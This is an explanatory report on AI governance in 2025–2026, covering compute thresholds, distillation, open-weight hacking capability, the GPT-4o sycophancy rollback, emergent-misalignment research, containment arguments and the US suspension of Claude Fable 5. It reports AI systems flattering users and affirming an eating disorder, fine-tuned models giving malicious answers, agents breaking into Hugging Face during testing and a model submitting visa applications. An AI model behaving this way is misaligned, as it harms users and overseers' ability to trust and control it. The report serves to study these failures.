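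There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress, however. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important improvements on small models and searched the literature for others. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain, while Epoch AI's figures imply a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. They attribute most of the rest to replacing an older design with the transformer, which is used in today's language models and has a greater advantage in larger training runs. If they are right, a laboratory with few chips benefits much less from algorithmic progress than one with many.

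Recent evidence from Moonshot is consistent with the usual estimate. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that K3 turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation, K2, which had come out a year earlier. This is Moonshot's own measurement. Fortune (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that a chip shortage had forced the company to "focus on fundamental research and efficiency".

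Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that the requirement falls threefold each year. After t years it is 10^26 ÷ 3^t, and it reaches 10^25 when 3^t = 10:

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Fall in required compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
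| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.4 years |

At the prices in the earlier training-run example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $55 million and 10^25 FLOP costs about $5.5 million. Many more companies can afford $5.5 million, even before chips get cheaper.

### A legal threshold in FLOP

Lawmakers favor training compute as a regulatory threshold because they can set it before anyone knows what a model will do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

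These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission could fine developers of such models starting a year later. When the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act in November 2025, it did not propose changing the threshold.

R1 matched one of OpenAI's best models in mathematics, although its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the training-compute threshold. The extra training that made it a reasoning model added only about 5% to the chip-hours. R1 also does much of its computation when it answers a question, and that computation is not included in the training total.

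To keep matching the same level of ability, the threshold would have to fall threefold each year. After about four years it would be near 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. If the threshold stays fixed, more and more models with abilities that once seemed alarming will fall below it. But it will still cover the largest new models, which is useful if the worst unknown dangers appear at the frontier.

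Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. To use these powers well, it has to find out what models can do, and it may learn this about an open-weight model only after the weights are public.

### Learning from another model's answers

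Abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek openly trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest. A model of the same size scored only 47% after DeepSeek instead gave it the trial-and-error training used for R1.

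A developer can also distil a hosted model by sending it questions and saving the answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, later alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If he meant Fable 5, copying it could hardly have contributed to more than the last stages of K3's training, because Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Learning from other companies' models is common. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 early in the training of its own Inkling model.

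The owner of a hosted model can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. When a model's weights are public, its developer can't even tell whether someone is distilling it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and weaker methods to steal. The argument is strongest while Chinese companies depend on American models, and nobody outside those companies knows how much they do. It still weakens the common objection that if the leaders slow down, their rivals will carry on at the same speed.

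### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking skills

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured how long before each open model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model of mid-2024, was 71 days behind, and R1 was 130 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap has varied without clearly closing.

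Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at breaking into software during training, and tried to limit this ability before publishing the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text and to security exercises later in training, removed both, and kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Each test gave the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tests and the published version on 81%.

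The published model therefore failed twice as often as the uncut one, but it remained very capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's skill at understanding and writing software, which overlaps heavily with skill at exploiting it.

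Removing material from training is still a better safeguard for an open-weight model than teaching it to refuse, because it leaves less hidden ability for a user to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from the start without text relevant to biological weapons, and found that the models resisted thousands of steps of retraining on such text. Moonshot removed material later in training, so its safeguard is probably easier to undo.

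Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the published K3.1 Pro model on simulated company networks and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference means little. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, and K3.1 Pro never refused a task. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model got through the hardest one.

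Moonshot had defended the release by saying that it didn't want open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results don't contradict this, since they compare K3.1 Pro with a model five months older than the published weights. But Anthropic can monitor Mythos 5's users and block dangerous requests, which nobody can do for K3.1 Pro.

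### What control remains

Running many copies of a published model still takes chips. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips running V3 and R1 produced about 14,800 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second per copy, a million copies would need about 11,000 chips. These would draw perhaps a seventh of the power of one Abilene building, so an inspector could find the data centre but would have many others of that size to check. K3.1 Pro has four times as many weights as R1 and would need more chips.

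The delay between frontier models and their open equivalents also provides some control. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This lets defenders forecast what anyone will soon be able to download. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open equivalents in 2027. Governments and companies could use the delay to fix important software, but it is little help to anyone who can't act that quickly, such as a hospital with old equipment.

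A company has full control over its weights until it publishes them, and a government can influence the decision to publish. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have applied to Moonshot, however, and keeping an ability out of public hands would require every company that has it to hold back. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the model Moonshot had deliberately weakened.

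Tests that come after a model's weights are published can't prevent their release. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it published the weights, and it could still have withdrawn the model during that time. AISI published its results 34 days after the weights came out.

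## Behaviour that nobody programmed: the GPT-4o flattery update of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged some users' harmful ideas. Nobody at OpenAI had programmed this behaviour, and the company's tests had not revealed it. The episode is a good test of the claim that people program an AI system's behaviour.

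### A line of code and a training step

If an ordinary program leaves lawsuits out of its financial summaries, a programmer can correct the faulty line and leave the rest alone. Training instead relies on an error score, which is high when the model's output is bad. For each weight, a program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

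new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Imagine a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, which is currently 2. For an input of 3, its output is 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.1.

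Ledger, the made-up model that summarises financial reports, has 100 billion weights, and every training step adjusts all of them. Its training text contains 10 trillion tokens, so if each step uses 10 million, training takes a million steps. Each weight is therefore the result of a million small adjustments, most of which had nothing to do with lawsuits. Each weight also helps produce summaries of every kind.

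This is why Ledger's makers have no line of code to correct, and why further training may change other behaviour too, or only hide the fault. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### What OpenAI changed

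OpenAI published a short account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattery and excessive agreement.

According to the fuller account, OpenAI updates ChatGPT by first training the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

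For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

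| Share of main signal and thumbs in the reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the new shares, training favours flattery, although nobody asked for it and neither signal changed its opinion of either answer.

### Good test results and a bad model

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

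The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had just added to the training reward. A model trained to please users will tend to get good feedback in the trial too.

Many of the answers were merely embarrassing, but some were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though many probably never noticed the change, which lasted a few days.

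OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company reworded the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The "just software" view is right about the rollback. GPT-4o was hosted and OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could replace the model for everyone at once. But OpenAI restored the whole earlier model instead of finding and correcting a fault in the new weights, so it also lost whatever the update had improved.

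Restoring old weights also can't undo what a model has already done. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and switching them off could not reverse the intrusion.

### Bad code and unrelated questions

The flattery had an obvious likely cause, since users often reward agreement. In early 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a narrow task. The training data was 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure.

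They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure is more representative, because the researchers had picked the small set for its interesting answers. The original GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers.

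The comparison groups rule out some simple explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the requests said it was for teaching. The insecure code therefore can't have been the cause by itself. The researchers also tried a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the model trained on insecure code, which refused to provide a recipe for napalm. So Betley's training had done something other than remove the model's refusals.

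### Competing explanations

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The researchers attribute the effect to "personas", character patterns that a model learns from the many people and fictional characters in its training text. They used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One of these corresponded to toxic characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, such answers became rarer.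 In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text about villains and domination.

Giordani thinks the bad training mainly erodes the good behaviour that developers added earlier. He compared three versions of a model: before that earlier training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The first and third versions gave a violent answer similar, fairly high probabilities, while the second gave it a very low one. He also found that identical code often pushed the model's weights in unrelated or opposite directions depending on whether the request said the code was for teaching.

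Wang and colleagues have evidence against a simple version of this account. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Erosion of safety training can't explain that result, though erosion of the model's general training as a helpful assistant might. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and methods.

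Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights, so the effect may matter most for the largest models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that apparently minor properties of the training data, such as answer length, greatly changed how easily models became misaligned and how easily they recovered. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rate depends on the questions and on the AI model that grades the answers. The effect is real but easy to exaggerate, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset whether it will occur.

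### How much researchers can see inside

Even if nobody wrote a behaviour, someone might be able to find it by examining the model's weights. Interpretability research aims to do this and has had some success. Wang and colleagues could sometimes use the toxic feature to detect that a model was misaligned before this showed in its answers. But they found the feature by searching for the cause of behaviour they already knew about, which is easier than listing everything a new model might do.

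Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain completely how a model works. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved from this aim towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making better progress. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

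Lindsey also sees urgency because developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change of direction that Google DeepMind's team had already made.

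Cammarata is less cautious about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons is only a start, because a model's behaviour depends on how huge numbers of them interact.

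### Why no test works for every program

Some researchers think mathematics rules out reliable control of very advanced AI, however good the tools become. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, in every case, whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

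Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. Suppose someone had a test that correctly showed, for any program, whether running it would harm people.

1. Take any program T and seal it off so that it can't affect the outside world.
2. Write a larger program that runs T and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The larger program harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
4. The harm test would therefore also tell us whether T stops, for every T, which Turing proved impossible.

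The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single test gives the right answer for every possible program, which leaves open whether a particular program can be tested. For example, anyone can read a program that prints "hello" and stops, and see that it is harmless. Similarly, no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, but mathematicians still prove theorems.

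An operator who accepts losing some harmless programs can also refuse to run anything that a checker can't clear, and so doesn't need a perfect test. The proof doesn't rule this out, but Alfonseca and colleagues exclude it by definition, because they count an AI as containable only if the controls block its harmful actions and allow all the others.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the proof and recommend building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe. They point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops. If inputs have a limited length, someone could in principle check them all. For Ledger, a report of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take this many forms:

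100,000^10,000 = 10^50,000

No computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. The obstacle is the number of cases, however, and not undecidability.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that substitutes a safe output whenever a "judge" program rejects the original. This works if the judge is right, but they admit that defining a good judge is the main difficulty. The GPT-4o update illustrates the difficulty, because OpenAI's trial users in effect acted as judges and approved of the flattery.

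Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers can prove some restricted programs correct, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would be useful only without such restrictions. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about engineering, not part of the proof. They also observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They write that computability theory cannot answer whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

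### What Yampolskiy asks of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) focuses on the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both control and safety, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could halt at once in the middle of a motorway, pull onto the hard shoulder, or guess that the passenger wants a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. In the extreme case, it would take the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Literal obedience can be dangerous, but if the car always decides for itself, nobody is in charge of it. The example shows a trade-off, but a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder gives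 the passenger a good deal of both control and safety.

He also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can control all advanced AI. In the proof, someone takes a safe program, removes the safeguards and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This can happen to an open-weight model, but it depends on somebody getting hold of the program, which a company or a government may be able to prevent.

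The main disagreement is over how much partial control is worth. Yampolskiy writes that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a measure that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be extremely valuable, even without a guarantee. His conclusion is also about controlling a system once it exists. If he is right, people have more reason to control development, because they could still decide not to build the system. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly said that a proof of impossibility would help people agree not to build dangerous AI.

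In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) restate the impossibility argument and propose letting AI agents with different aims restrain one another. They tested the idea in ten debates among language models, where the open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones. These debates provide little evidence that a mixture of agents would restrain a dangerous one.

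### The case for ordinary engineering failure

Many engineers think better practice could fix everything that went wrong in these episodes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames lapses in quality control. OpenAI also responded as a software company might, by adding tests for flattery, promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and giving more weight to expert testers' impressions.

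Schreiber and Goldstein likewise call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on 200 harmless examples.

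These results are good evidence that developers can fix a problem they know about. But choosing when to stop requires a test for misalignment, and before Betley's experiment few people would have thought to run one on a model trained to write code. OpenAI likewise added its test for flattery after users complained. It now says that it can't predict every issue and that some problems will appear only in use.

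The flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations. Suppose a model instead does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A trial of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a single case, so anyone estimating the model's risk has to allow for behaviour that no test has shown. If 500 million people then each had one conversation a week, about 500 would encounter it in the first week.

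## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Fourteen months after OpenAI voluntarily withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

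### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. It was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, its Project Glasswing partners, for defending computer systems.

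At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government had learned of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

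Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because millions of foreign nationals live in the United States. The only sure way to obey was to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

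### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which also restrict AI chips. The Commerce Department's BIS usually changes these rules for all exporters at once, but it can also inform a single company that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS did this to Nvidia in August 2022, several weeks before the first general rules on chips, and again in April 2025 for the H20. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Anthropic letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, is an order of this "is informed" type.

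Such a letter needs no draft, hearing, public comment or agreement from other departments. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The government did not publish the order at first, so lawyers at Just Security had to infer from press reports that its likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

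The ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff because of the "deemed exports" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies that use such models to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. An American bank with foreign analysts in New York, for example, could have the same problem as Anthropic.

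It is less clear that using a hosted model involves an export at all. The customer sends a question and gets text back, while the weights stay on the owner's computers. In 2009 BIS advised that letting foreign customers use American computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. A reply could contain controlled technical information, such as details of a weapon, but hardly any do. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids this difficulty by requiring a licence to ship the chips, not to use them.

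Three days after the letter arrived, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were murky. The government lifted the order after 18 days, too soon for courts to settle whether it was lawful. The next company to get such a letter will therefore know little more than Anthropic did about whether it could win a challenge.

Besides a fast legal instrument, the government needed someone who could carry out the order. Fable 5 had an identifiable owner with offices in San Francisco, and every copy ran on computers where that owner could cut off access. Some of these computers belonged to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered the model to their cloud customers, but all three are large American companies that the government can easily find.

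The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce the controls by tracking goods with serial numbers. This is a fair criticism of the order as Lutnick wrote it, since Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. But the government didn't have to track anything to get the model switched off. The institute's argument applies much better to published weights, which the government couldn't have withdrawn with a letter because the copies are on other people's machines.

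### Security concern and disproportion

The government publicly explained little of its reasoning, but there was a serious case for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the general public. At launch, Anthropic said it doubted anyone could make such safeguards perfect. An official who heard of a weakness in them might reasonably suspend the model before investigating, because nobody can reverse a successful attack on a hospital, and the owner can restore a hosted model within a day.

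Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the weakness narrow and argued that it did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It wrote that other models already on the market could do the same things and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic expected the standard to "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to every company. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute and based on technical facts.

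Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but its later tests support that description. Every model it tested, including older and smaller ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the most serious result in the report that had alarmed the government. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

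On this evidence, the order is easier to defend as a weekend precaution than as an 18-day ban. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other public models within hours of getting the letter, and government testers could have repeated the comparison in a few days.

The order was also poorly suited to the government's concern. A weakness in a model's safeguards is as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones, but export law gave Lutnick power only over foreign users. The order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and so could not apply it to foreigners alone. Otherwise, Americans could have gone on using a model that the government considered too dangerous for foreigners.

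### How the models came back

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, whose researchers had written the report. On 26 June Lutnick eased the ban in a letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, that removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5 then returned to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

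According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to do three things in exchange for the lifting of the controls. It would actively look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of interrupting more harmless programming work. It also made several promises about the future:

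- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious new weaknesses and misuse.
- It will provide staff and a large amount of compute for joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

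Some of this only continued work that Anthropic and the government had been doing for nearly two years. Early access may still matter more in the long run than the suspension, because officials can learn about a model before anyone depends on it. But Anthropic didn't promise to hold back a model if the testers objected, so the government would need something like another letter from Lutnick to stop a release.

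### Access stopped, development did not

The order had very different effects on different activities:

| Activity | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Use of Mythos 5 by named US organisations | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use by Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred | Allowed, at least for Mythos 5 | Allowed |
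| Use by Anthropic's American staff | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Use of other Claude models | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Training of new models | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred |

The order affected internal research only through its ban on use by foreign staff. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and for two weeks those at Anthropic could not lawfully use its best models, presumably not even to help repair the safeguards. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models. The order did not require Anthropic to stop any research or training, and the company did not report stopping any.

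The suspension probably had very little effect on the pace of AI development, because Anthropic kept its weights, chips and data, and its competitors kept selling their own models. A year-long suspension would have had a larger effect, because sales of one model help pay for training the next. Fear of another sudden order might also make companies more cautious about what they release, or lead them to keep their best models in-house for longer. In that case, progress would look slower to the public than it was.

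A ban on customer access also can't prevent accidents inside the companies. Suspending OpenAI's products would not have stopped its agents from breaking into Hugging Face a month later, because they did so during the company's own tests.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

After a summer of such incidents, the government tried a much gentler approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the Accord isn't limited to systems far beyond human ability.

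The text fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
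2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

These promises are better suited to the summer's incidents than the June order was, because they apply while a model is still in training. They cover keeping each system within bounds, but do not limit how capable the systems may become or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run voluntarily, not because of the Accord.

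The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to make its measures law. Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

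The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

In October 2026, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this demand to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

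The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the task force and the six companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, a weaker promise than the others.

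These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the audit is any good. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but accounting standards determine what those auditors look for, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The AI companies are to write their own minimum standards, and they have only a month after hiring an auditor to put them in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still have kept its promise.

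## AI companies' attempts to slow down, 2023 to 2026

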